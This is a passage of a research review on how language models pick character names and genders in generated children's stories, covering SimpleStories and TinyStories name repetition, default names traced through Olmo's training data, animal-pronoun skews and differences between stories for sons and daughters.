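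Either GPT-4o-mini was more likely to choose Mia than other names, or the prompts offered Mia more often. The order of the names in the list could also have contributed. Bhetwal and colleagues gave small models a choice of two names and found a strong bias toward the first, though their models and task were different.

### Whether SimpleStories repeats names less

SimpleStories is less formulaic than TinyStories. Its most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.49% of stories, while the most common one in TinyStories appears in 59.38%. The rate is lower even though SimpleStories has longer stories, averaging about 225 words against 175, which gives any phrase more chances to occur. Much of the remaining repetition is in descriptions of feelings, such as "felt a spark of" and "felt the weight of".

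The names do not show the same improvement. "A girl named Mia" appears in 2.97% of stories, or nearly 60,000 if the sample represents all two million English ones. The Mia, Leo and Samuel phrases together appear in at most 7.9% of stories. The names themselves may be more common, because the phrases miss characters introduced in other ways. They recurred this often even though the generator had a list of alternatives and 1.8 million combinations of subject and style to work with.

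Name frequencies are harder to compare between corpora when some stories leave their characters unnamed. Suppose every story in one corpus has a named hero, and 6% of those heroes are called Mia. In a second corpus, half the heroes have no name, and 6% of the rest are called Mia. The share of stories with a hero called Mia falls from 6% to 3%, even though the generator is just as repetitive when it names a hero. To distinguish more varied names from fewer named characters, a study of SimpleStories would have to report how many of its stories have a named character.

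Finke and colleagues' other test of variety was unlikely to catch repeated names. They had GPT-4o-mini read four random stories from one corpus at a time and score the set for diversity of content and style. SimpleStories scored much higher. But if each story has a 2.97% chance of introducing a girl named Mia, the probability that at least two of the four do so is

1 − 0.9703⁴ − 4 × 0.0297 × 0.9703³ ≈ 0.005

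or one set in 200, and the whole test, for both corpora together, used only 200 sets. A name can be in tens of thousands of stories and still almost never appear twice in front of such a judge.

The prompt has a similar weakness, because it asks for variety only within a batch. To save money, the team requested several stories at once, twelve in the sample prompt, and told the generator to make them as different from each other as possible. The generator has access to the names it has already used in a batch but not to those in earlier batches, so nothing in the prompt would stop it from reusing a name such as Mia. Mozo Quesada and colleagues identify this as a general limit of prompts that ask for variety, since the model handles each request separately while repeated names accumulate across the corpus.

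Their experiments also show why it is not enough for one favourite name to disappear. When they gave models a list of banned names, other names became the new favourites. SimpleStories instead supplied names to use, and nobody seems to have tested that method in the same way. A supplied list should at least limit which names can become favourites. It also limits variety, since a corpus that uses only names from a list of fifty can't have an effective number of names above fifty, however many stories it contains.

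The limited evidence suggests that names are less concentrated in SimpleStories than in TinyStories. The three most common names in SimpleStories have fairly similar counts, and none appears in a large share of stories in the phrases counted. In TinyStories, Lily seems to be about as common as some of the most basic nouns in a child's vocabulary. The size of the improvement is unknown. A fair comparison would take the word after "girl named" or "boy named" in both corpora, with or without "little" in front, and calculate the effective number of names for each. Both datasets are public and the search is simple, so someone could do this in an afternoon.

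### Which groups the names suggest

In the vocabulary that appears to come from TinyStories, the human names among the first 1,700 or so entries are all familiar in English-speaking countries. They include Lucy, Bob, Amy, Anna, Sally, Jack, Jane, John and Sarah. Less common names would come later in the vocabulary, so their absence here doesn't show that the corpus has none, but the most frequent names in a student model's training data are of this type.

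Mia, Leo and Samuel add little variety. Mia was already a frequent name in the older TinyStories vocabulary, and all three names, though used in many countries, would be ordinary in an American classroom. But they account for at most 7.9% of the stories, and three phrases are too little evidence to tell whether the other names in SimpleStories are much more varied or similar to these.

Looking up names in a register would not easily settle which ethnicities a corpus represents. *First Name LILY*, a page on the name-statistics website MyNameStats, reports that 31.1% of Americans called Lily are Asian or Pacific Islander, compared with 4.9% of the population, and 43.7% are White, compared with 63.9%. With the fractional counting that Shieh and colleagues used, a corpus in which every child was called Lily would have a representation ratio of 6.3 for Asian and Pacific Islander characters and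 0.7 for White ones, so it would appear to underrepresent White children. The website is a weak source and its figures may be quite inaccurate, but better figures would leave the same problem, because the story of Lily in her ancient house gives her no ethnicity.

The rest of the SimpleStories prompt does little to widen the range. "Cultural traditions" is one of the 48 topics, so it would appear in about 2% of prompts if the program chose evenly, and most of the others are subjects like pirates, dinosaurs and enchanted forests. Finke and colleagues note that the content of their categories may not suit every language, and that an international perspective must be balanced against local traditions. They also produced two million stories in Japanese, where a list containing Mia and Samuel would be a much odder choice, but their phrase counts cover only the English stories.

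## Why different models choose the same names

Lily is probably the most common name in TinyStories, which was written by OpenAI models that are now several years old. Current models use other names most often. The best evidence about these names comes from general fiction and requests for imaginary adults, not children's stories, so they are a poor guide to the names in a children's corpus. The process that produces the names should be much the same, though.

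### How a name becomes a default

When a prompt doesn't specify a character's name, one name is more likely than any other, though its lead may be small after pre-training. Preference training can widen that lead even if nobody cares about the name, because raters seem to like what is familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which people choosing between equally correct answers tended to favour the one that a base model rated as more probable.

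The textbook form of RLHF raises the score of a model's answers while penalising drift from the starting model. Let *p* be a name's starting probability and *β* the weight of the penalty. If the taste for the familiar adds *a* ln *p* to the score, and the stories are otherwise equally good, training leaves each name with a probability proportional to

p^(1 + a/β)

When *a* equals *β*, this squares the odds between any two names. If one name had 60% of the draws and the others had 25%, 10% and 5%, the first would rise to 82.8%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have the same effect, but this change is built into the model. Reversing it would require a temperature of 2, which would also flatten the probabilities for every other draw in the story.

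Even raising the temperature would sometimes make little difference. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts where every option should have been equally likely. More than 94% of calls gave the same option, and its raw score was in some cases more than 14 points ahead. At a temperature of 1, a 14-point gap means odds of about 1.2 million to one. At 2, the highest setting many services allow, the odds are still about 1,100 to one. Reducing them to two to one would take a temperature of about 20, which would turn the rest of the text into gibberish. These prompts didn't ask for stories, so the gaps between names may be smaller.

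Because a generator handles each request separately, it also keeps producing the same name. Across 19 of the models that Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested, the most common name belonged to an average of 20.9% of named characters. In the four model families that could run with or without reasoning, names were slightly more concentrated with reasoning switched on.

The most common name depends on how the character is described. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each of nine descriptions. A software developer was Marcus Chen all 100 times. A woman living in York was always Eleanor, with 15 different surnames. For "the protagonist", 40 of the 100 characters had the first name Elena, with 18 different surnames, although the most common full name, Mara Chen, appeared only 11 times. Most characters in young children's stories have no surname,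 so this variety in surnames would disappear.

Models favor a different set of names for bedtime stories, though it overlaps with the set for general fiction. Lily is not among the names that Hamilton and Mimno list as common in general stories. Leo, which recurs in SimpleStories, also appears in general fiction, where Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that 7.5% of named characters in English had that name.

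### Four models and a lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno studied what models write when the prompt gives almost no detail. They sent five such prompts, 1,000 times each, to a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo and to three commercial models, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. From the resulting 20,000 stories, they extracted names, settings and professions, and kept the 663 words that at least two of the models had used. They then used a statistical cut-off to select the 11 most widespread.

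At least one of those 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. Three are names: Elias (26.5%), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%). One is a setting, "lighthouse" (51.2%), and seven are professions. The most common profession is "keeper" (48.1%), and the other six, such as "clockmaker" and "librarian", each appear in 1.9% to 6.6% of stories. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

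People use these words far less often. In a collection of 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum, the shares of stories containing each of the 11 words add up to 1.4%, so at most 1.4% of the stories contain any of them. The comparison is not quite fair. Hamilton and Mimno picked the words because the models favour them, and the forum's writers were answering specific prompts. People told simply to write a story would be a better comparison group. Still, neither problem could plausibly explain the difference between 1.4% and 88.3%.

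Some press coverage has exaggerated the result. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* reported that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two-thirds of all the stories. In fact, 66.6% of the stories contain at least one of the words "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper", as *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026) correctly explains. Elias appears in only 26.5% of the stories, so Elias the lighthouse keeper can't appear in more than that. The surname Thorne also doesn't come from this study, which counted only first names. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* credits a software engineer, Daniel May, with noticing the character earlier in 2026.

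The abstract of the paper also says that the models differ little. That is true of the 11 words as a group but not of the names, as the rates per million words show:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

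Each name comes mostly from one model, and Claude hardly uses any of them. The pooled percentages therefore understate how repetitive a single model can be. Mara appears in 16.7% of all the stories, but almost all of those are by GPT-5.4-Mini, so the name must appear in at least 60% of that model's stories. A corpus built with only one model will repeat names at that model's rate.

The models share names to a lesser degree. Elias is only a minor character in the GPT and Olmo stories, but his name is more than 300 times as frequent there as in published novels. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found similar overlaps with a different prompt that required a story to include five pictured things in a fixed order. Elias was the most common name for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and one version of Ministral, and Elara was the most common for several versions of Qwen. Other names were common in only one model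 family. For example, Gemma, a Google model, named 68 characters Tiber in about 200 stories.

### Following the names through the training data

The obvious explanation is that the models copied these names from what they read. Hamilton and Mimno could check this for Olmo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They compared the models' stories with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, with the web text used in pre-training, and with the examples used in post-training. A classifier separated fiction from everything else in the last two. It was imperfect: in a test, about a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were not. The rates are again per million words:

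| Name | Novels | Fiction in pre-training | Fiction in post-training | Olmo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |

Novels and web fiction can't explain why Olmo uses the names Elara, Elias and Mara so often. All three are rare in both, and Elara, the name Olmo uses most, is the rarest. The order is reversed in the post-training stories, where Elara is the most common, followed by Elias and then Mara, as in Olmo's output. The gaps between the names are wider in Olmo's output than in those stories, as the formula for preference training would predict, with a power of about 2.7. Three names are too few to test the formula, and their order could match by chance one time in six, but the pattern points to post-training.

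The puzzle is how little material there was. Post-training included 78,958 stories, and only 3,053 of them, or 3.9%, contain any of the 11 words. Even that figure includes stories with nothing more distinctive than a baker or a mayor. The share rises through the stages of post-training:

| Stage | Stories | Share with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
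| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Most of the stories came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of those contained one of the words. The higher shares in the later stages are consistent with preference training having strengthened a weak habit. But DPO trains a model on the difference between an accepted answer and a rejected one, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answers. If "lighthouse" was just as common in the rejected stories, these pairs would not have taught the model to favour it.

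They guess at why so few stories could have had such a large effect. Much of the other fiction in the post-training data was fan fiction about existing characters or had adult content. If alignment (training a model to behave acceptably) led Olmo to avoid both, a quiet tale about a lighthouse keeper might be the safest kind of story left. They did not test this idea and leave it to future work. They also did not sample stories from Olmo at each stage of its training, which would show when the name Elara became common, or retrain it without the 3,053 stories, which would show whether those stories were responsible.

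A simpler possible explanation does not assume a preference for safety. Requests for fan fiction usually come with their characters, so a model learns very little from them about naming new ones. Its default names depend on how often each name appears in stories whose prompts left the name open. Nobody has counted those stories separately. If they are a small part of the 78,958, Elias and Elara could be fairly common among them, and much less amplification would be needed to explain how often Olmo uses these names now. This is consistent with Hamilton and Mimno's finding that the lighthouse stories were most concentrated in generic fiction, where prompts would leave names open.

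The overlap between models from different companies is harder to explain. Hamilton and Mimno think all current developers likely used the same preference data, but only Olmo's can be inspected. Conversations with ChatGPT are an obvious way for names to spread, because a language model wrote the stories in them. A name that one company's model often used in 2023 could have entered the training data of several other companies' models.

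Post-training affects variety differently in different models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some model families lose most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in DPO. On some tasks, some models vary more than the human answers or other data they are supposed to match. Researchers therefore have to establish the cause of a default name separately for each model, and so far they have traced it only for Olmo, and only partly.

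### Names that arrive together

Stories usually have more than one character, and a model may not choose their names independently. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested this in *The Ghost Couple* by asking versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT to write about fictional experts, for example in a short biography of a marine biologist or a scene with two scientists. They wrote 30 prompts for a single expert, 30 for a pair and 30 for a trio.

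Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, named the expert Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time when it wrote about only one. When it wrote about a pair, it usually put her with Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about one expert, and 37% of its pairs were Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova. GPT's most common name was Elara Voss, used at most 23% of the time, and she had no regular partner.

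Two popular names will sometimes meet by chance, so the share of answers with both names needs a baseline. If the draws were independent, it would be the product of the two separate shares:

| Claude version | Elena Vasquez | Marcus Chen | Both, if independent | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 60% | 30% | 18% | 23% |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 37% | 27% | 10% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 23% | 20% | 5% | 13% |
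| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 20% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, Marcus Chen and Elena Vasquez appeared together at least twice as often as they would if the names were chosen independently. Every Sonnet 4.5 answer with a Marcus Chen also had an Elena Vasquez, though there were only three such answers. Brzozowski and Chung describe the pairing as far above chance, but the evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4, where the pair is most common. With 30 prompts, the difference between 18% and 23% is only one or two answers, which is not far above chance.

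A language model chooses each word based on the text before it, so a name like "Elena Vasquez" changes the probabilities for the next name. As a result, a corpus can repeat whole casts as well as single characters. Counting the pairs of names that appear in the same story would detect this repetition, which a count of individual names would miss.

The couple appeared less often in later versions, and Brzozowski and Chung conclude that Anthropic was actively suppressing the names. The only evidence they give is the decline, which new training data could also have caused. A name that is rare on these prompts can also still be common on others. Sonnet 4.5 never used Marcus Chen in its answers about a single expert, but when Voss asked the same model for a software developer, it used the name 100 times out of 100.

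These casts look diverse. Brzozowski and Chung compared each surname with an ordinary one of the same origin, treating Vasquez as Spanish or Latino, Chen as East Asian, Okafor as Nigerian, Thorne as English, Petrova as Russian and Voss as German. Claude Opus 4 often completed its trio with an Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo, so the three scientists seemed to come from three continents. A corpus that used only this trio could have good representation ratios for several groups, but its effective number of names would be three, one each for characters of Latin American, Chinese and Nigerian descent.

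Much of this apparent diversity also depends on the surnames. If a story for four-year-olds introduces these characters by first name only, as Elena, Marcus and Amara, nothing in the name Marcus suggests that he is Chinese.

### Whether a forced choice predicts an invented name

Offering a model two names and recording which it picks takes far fewer resources than collecting stories. Bhetwal and colleagues did this 300,000 times with small models that run on a researcher's own machines. The models chose names for people in sentences about events such as starting high school or celebrating a 45th birthday. The names were popular in the United States in the 1980s or the 2010s. The paper mentions six models in its abstract but reports results for five, with 60,000 answers each, and is inconsistent about which versions of Llama and Gemma it used.

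On average, the models preferred names that were female, popular, from the older decade and associated by Americans with white people. Sex had the clearest effect. Other things being equal, the odds favoured the female name by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, depending on the model. Race had the weakest effect, and not all the models preferred whiter names. Three leaned slightly towards them and two very slightly away.

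Models do not show the same preference for popular names when they invent names themselves. In the English stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied, the five most common names were Elara, Tiber, Leo, Elias and Maya. None was among the 100 most popular names in the American birth register for 2008, the year they used for comparison. Elara accounted for 18% of named characters, while the most popular name in the register, Jacob, accounted for 0.7% of births. Leo and Maya might well be in the top 100 of a newer register, but Elara and Tiber would not be near the top.

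The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a model that is free to write any name gives Elara a probability of 20%, Emma 2% and Ava 1%. A forced choice between Emma and Ava will show that the model prefers Emma, the more popular name, by two to one. It will not reveal the preference for Elara unless Elara is one of the options, and a list of the 500 most popular names is unlikely to include it. The contexts also differ, since a sentence about retirement savings calls for a different sort of name than a fairy tale does.

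A direct test of whether a model's choices between names predict the names in its stories would use the same model for both tasks. It would collect the names the model invents in a few thousand stories, pair each with an equally common name from the birth register, and check whether the model picks the name from its stories. Nobody appears to have done this. On the related question of gender and jobs, Lum and colleagues found weak correlations between short tests and bedtime stories, which is a reason to expect short tests to reveal little about the names in stories.

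## Girls, boys and animals: gender in generated stories

For animal characters without a name, pronouns are the main clue to gender. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to complete a story in up to three sentences. In the opening they supplied, an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and its destination was a farm, kitchen, river or store. They ran every combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures, producing 23,800 stories.

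### Very few female animals

A coreference program linked each pronoun to the right character. The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2% (513 stories). In another 38.2% it had a neutral pronoun, almost always "it". In the remaining 19% the model used no pronoun and repeated "the bear" or "the pig".

Even 2.2% may be too high. In a hand check, one in five stories the program had labelled feminine were really neutral or had no pronoun. If that error rate holds for the whole corpus, the true share is below 2%.

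More than half of the female characters were cats. Each animal appeared in 3,400 stories, and only 43 of the rabbits, 19 of the dogs and 8 of the bears were female. Of the animals who went to the kitchen, 1.8% were female, compared with 2.4% of those who went to the farm, although a stereotype might suggest more female characters in the kitchen. Temperature made little difference.

For comparison, the researchers used human answers from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys*, a data-journalism project that Walsh had worked on. It gave 1,327 people nearly the same task, with a cover story to hide its interest in gender. They made 39.9% of the animals masculine and 13.4% feminine. The respondents were readers of one publication who saw the survey on social media or by email and could win merchandise. More of them were women than men. They are a useful comparison group, but they don't represent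 the public or people who write for children.

All the human stories were set at a river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories. In those, 31.6% of the animals were masculine and 2.8% feminine. The models therefore used "he" less often than people did. People wrote female characters about five times as often as the models did, compared with the six times that Finkley and colleagues report from all four settings.

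### Female animals are scarce in books too

Children's books have a similar but milder skew. *Sixty years of gender representation in children's books* (Casey, Novick and Lourenco, 2021) examined 3,280 books from 1960 to 2020 that had a single male or female protagonist. In fiction, there were 0.95 male leads for each female lead when the character was human, and 3.09 when it was an animal, a toy, a vehicle or some other non-human. The Pudding found that 66.1% of the animal characters in about 300 popular picture books were male and 31.3% were female.

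Leaving out characters with no stated gender puts these sources on the same scale:

| Source | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|
| Animals in popular picture books (The Pudding) | 32% |
| Non-human leads in children's fiction (Casey and colleagues) | 24% |
| Animals in readers' river stories (The Pudding) | 25% |
| Animals in six models' river stories (Finkley and colleagues) | 8% |
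| Animals in all six models' stories (Finkley and colleagues) | 5% |

The three human figures are fairly close, even though one comes from readers' quick answers and the other two from published books. The models' figures are far below all three, so copying children's authors would not be enough to explain the models' output.

The gender balance of characters also varies with the author's gender. Among the books Casey and colleagues studied, men wrote 2.95 male human leads for each female one, and women wrote 0.75. Women's non-human leads were still mostly male, at 2.27 to one. In *Boys Write About Boys*, Hsiao, Banerji and Nation found a similar difference in the names used in 729 British children's books. Male names made up 62% of the names they counted, while boys made up 52% of the birth register. The share of male names was 71% for male authors and 55% for female authors.

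They also counted names in 105,369 stories that children aged 5 to 13 had entered in a national competition. In the boys' stories, 85% of the names were male. Girls used more female names than male ones, but older girls were close to an even split. Both counts include every mention of a name, so a hero named on every page is counted many times.

The gender balance of lead characters in books has improved. In the most recent five years that Casey and colleagues covered, there were 1.12 male leads for each female lead across all types of book. Books from an old library would therefore give a corpus a different reference population than books from a new bookshop.

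### Whether neutrality erases female characters

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral language can make bias worse while appearing to fix it. More than half of the models' animals have no gender, but 95% of the rest are male, so a child who hears these stories will meet hardly any female heroes. On this view, the neutral characters hide the imbalance and may also replace characters who would have been female.

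The first half of the argument is sound. A score that counts every neutral character as fair would rank Olmo 3 first among the six models and Mistral Medium second, even though only 9 of Mistral's 4,200 animals were female.

The second half requires a guess about what the models would have written if they had used fewer neutral characters. If neutrality displaces female characters, the more neutral models should have fewer of them. They don't:

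| Model | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |

The neutral share falls and the masculine share rises with each row down the table, while the feminine share stays below 4%. Among these models, neutral characters seem to replace male ones.

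A rough calculation from the river stories supports this. People gave a gender to 53.3% of their animals, compared with 34.4% for the models. If the models had matched the human rate but kept their own split between male and female, 4.3% of their animals would have been female instead of 2.8%. In the stories people wrote, 13.4% were female, so the models' tendency to leave more animals ungendered would account for only about a seventh of the gap.

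However, that calculation applies the same gender split to all seven animals, and cats are an exception. About 8% of the models' cats were female, 10% were male and 82% had no gender. If the neutral cats had divided in the same way as the gendered ones, 44% of all cats would have been female, raising the female share of the whole corpus from 2.2% to about 7%. Dividing the neutral dogs in the same way would add only about nine females to the current 19. Leaving animals without a gender may well reduce the number of female characters, but mainly among cats, the one animal that was often female when the models gave it a gender.

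The source of the neutrality is also unclear. In a University of Washington news release (2026), Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use it to avoid gender bias. The models' answers are more neutral than people's, which fits that hypothesis. But GPT-5.1 is much less neutral than the older GPT-4o, which would be unexpected under a settled policy at OpenAI. The task also encourages neutrality. The Pudding found "it" for only 2% of animals in picture books, but 46% of its readers' answers avoided "he" and "she", probably because that is easy to do in three sentences. A full-length bedtime story might have far fewer neutral animals.

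### Women in most of the jobs

Stories about working adults, which are not meant for children, lean toward women instead. Chen and colleagues collected 75 story openings from each model for each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. Every model wrote a smaller share of men than the American workforce has, by 14 to 29 percentage points on average.

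The order of the jobs from most female to most male remained conventional. The researchers ranked the occupations this way in each model's stories, then compared the ranking with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across the ten models, tau averaged 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the labour statistics. Ignoring ties, the models' rankings matched the ratings on about 82% of pairs of jobs and the statistics on about 78%.

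All ten models were closer to the ratings, but the difference is small and the ratings date from 2003. The result does clearly show that a model can shift nearly every job towards women and still make mechanics male more often than nurses.

Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the shift, perhaps because developers were trying to correct an older bias. Their evidence is that GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training became common, gave 82% of its stories a male lead. But GPT-2 XL is much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text. A better test would compare the base and chat versions of the same model.

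### Children's stories with stereotyped traits

Children's stories may not follow the pattern of the occupation stories. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) adapted the TinyStories prompt and collected 148,082 stories from five models for *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*. In some prompts they asked only for a simple story that a child could understand. In others they added one, two or six items from a list of 28, mostly personality traits that psychologists associate with men or women, such as assertiveness or empathy.

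They measured gender by counting words from a list of 14,255 gendered terms, including names. If 70% of a story's gendered words are male and 30% are female, its *gap* is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. A gap of 0 means balance, and a negative gap means more female words.

When the prompt named no trait, four of the five models leaned strongly male, with gaps from 0.386 to 0.468, meaning about seven in ten of their gendered words were male. The smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was almost balanced at −0.057, but human raters judged its stories the worst.

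Adding a trait moved the four larger models' stories towards the stereotype. In GPT-4o, for example, a female-typed trait lowered the gap by 0.206 and a male-typed one raised it by 0.097. Female-typed traits made the stories less male but not mostly female. Two traits of the same type usually had a larger effect than one, while a male-typed and a female-typed trait largely cancelled each other out. Pleasant traits also moved most models towards female words, even when the traits were male-typed.

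The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In three of the models, the average gap for all one-trait stories is smaller than the gap for either female-typed or male-typed traits. That is possible only if the few neutral items on the list, which include story endings, led to very female stories. The word count also covers all the characters, so it does not show which character had the trait.

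The result is surprising because the stock introductions in TinyStories lean towards girls. The prompts were similar, but the generators differed, and the TinyStories prompts also contained random words.

### Why the direction depends on the prompt

The differences between these studies are not just a matter of which models they tested. All three included GPT-4o, with very different results:

| Request | GPT-4o's output |
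|---|---|
| Up to three sentences about an animal | 40.2% masculine, 2.8% feminine |
| A simple story for a child, with no trait | About 72% of gendered words male |
| A story opening about a named adult with a given job | 19 points fewer men than in the workforce |

How often a model writes female characters depends on the prompt, which changes the probabilities of the words that follow. For example, "the bear" and "the main character, who is a lawyer" lead to different continuations. In children's books, non-human leads in fiction are male about three times as often as female, while human leads are close to balanced. A model could learn both patterns and reproduce or exaggerate either.

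The prompts also differ in whether they let a model leave a character's gender unspecified. Chen and colleagues required a full name, which nearly always implies a gender, whereas a bear can be left neutral. Requiring a name also brings in the model's default names, which don't affect an animal known only as "the dog". If the default for a scientist is Elena or Elara, most scientists will be women, even if the model has no general tendency to write about women.

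Even mentioning gender can change the result. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models short prompts about a person with some physical feature, such as long hair or a moustache. They rewrote the prompts to mention gender, to include an explicit instruction, or both. To measure the change, they took the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" under two versions of a prompt and calculated

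shift = ½ Σ |P₁(pronoun) − P₂(pronoun)|

If the probabilities go from 60% "he", 20% "she" and 20% "they" to 30%, 25% and 45%, the differences are 30, 5 and 25 points. Half their sum, 30 points, is the amount of probability that moved. In most of the models, mentioning gender shifted the probabilities by an average of around 60 points. Across all the prompt changes, "they" generally became more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied. When the researchers made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the measured bias changed and sometimes reversed.

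Some of that shift is unsurprising, because one prompt asked for the first word that comes to mind and its counterpart asked for the first "gendered pronoun". The outputs were also short completions, not stories. Still, a request for a story for "my daughter" mentions gender too, so its results may not apply to story requests that don't.

The mix of prompts can therefore create or hide a gender skew in a synthetic story corpus. Suppose half the stories are about people, 70% of them female, and half are about animals with a stated gender, 5% of them female. Overall, 37.5% of the characters are female, which looks like a moderate lean towards males, even though the people are mostly female and the animals almost all male. Corpus builders should count people and animals separately. Lum and colleagues found that bias in one kind of text barely predicts bias in another, which is a reason to separate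 other kinds of story too.

An experiment could isolate these causes by giving the same models the same plot and changing one thing at a time: whether the character is a bear or a child, whether it has a name, and whether the story is three sentences or three hundred words long. Finkley and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with human characters as one limitation of their study.

### Stories for daughters and stories for sons

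In the largest study of how stories for girls and boys differ, Muthukumarana and colleagues varied the child's gender and kept the rest of the prompt the same. A typical prompt introduced the user as a grandmother telling a bedtime story to her male or female child, said that the family descended from a rich culture in some country, and asked for 100 to 200 words. They planned 67,200 stories, five for each combination of 16 models, 35 countries, 12 narrators and the two genders, and had 62,873 after removing refusals and failed outputs.

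Their log-rate ratio compares how often a type of word appears in the two sets of stories:

G = ln(rate in sons' stories / rate in daughters' stories)

For agency, the rates per 1,000 words were 34.88 for sons and 32.14 for daughters. The ratio is 1.085, and its natural logarithm, G, is 0.082. The formula e^G − 1 converts G back into a percentage, here 8.5%. The logarithm is useful because swapping sons and daughters changes the sign of G but not its size.

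Pooling all the stories could mislead if, for example, a model that uses many agency words also failed more often on daughters' stories. To prevent this, they compared sons and daughters within each combination *k* of model, country and narrator. If C is the number of matching words and L is the total number of words, their model is

ln E[C_k] = ln L_k + α_k + θx

where *x* is +1 for sons and −1 for daughters. The term α_k covers everything that raises or lowers the rate for both recipients in that combination, such as a model's general fondness for brave heroes. Subtracting the daughters' equation from the sons' removes α_k and leaves

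ln(rate for sons) − ln(rate for daughters) = θ − (−θ) = 2θ

so the adjusted log-rate ratio is 2θ. The adjustment hardly changed the main results:

| Type of word | Daughters, per 1,000 words | Sons, per 1,000 words | Adjusted change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
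| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The career result is the most striking and the least reliable. The word list had only eight entries, and of its 320 matches, roughly 100 were in daughters' stories and 220 in sons'. Career words appeared about once in every 200 stories. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 65% to 174%. The direction is probably right for these eight words, but a list that also included "doctor", "baker" and "astronaut" might produce a different result.

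The differences in agency and communion words are small, though they rest on hundreds of thousands of matches. In a story of 150 words, the son gets about 0.4 more agency words than the daughter and 0.5 fewer communion words. Nobody would notice this in a single story, but over a year of nightly stories it would add about 150 agency words to some 1,800.

Subtracting the log change in communion words from the log change in agency words gives 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151, so the ratio of agency to communion words is 16.3% higher in sons' stories. The ratio was higher for sons in all 15 models with enough usable stories, though the difference for Mistral 7B was too small to be sure of. The difference was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 49%. Models reached similar balances in different ways. GPT-4.1 used fewer communion words for sons but about the same number of agency words, while Gemma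 3 12B used more agency words but about the same number of communion words.

The pattern held for all 12 narrators when the stories were pooled by narrator, and for all 35 countries when they were pooled by country. The narrator's gender made little difference to agency or communion but mattered more for sociability. Sons' stories had 11% fewer sociability words than daughters' stories when the narrator was female, and 18% fewer when the narrator was male.

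Words for immoral behaviour were 19% more common in sons' stories, a much larger difference than for words about moral behaviour. This suggests that the plots differ as well as the heroes. More villains in sons' stories would produce this difference and could also raise the agency count.

### How much the word counts reveal

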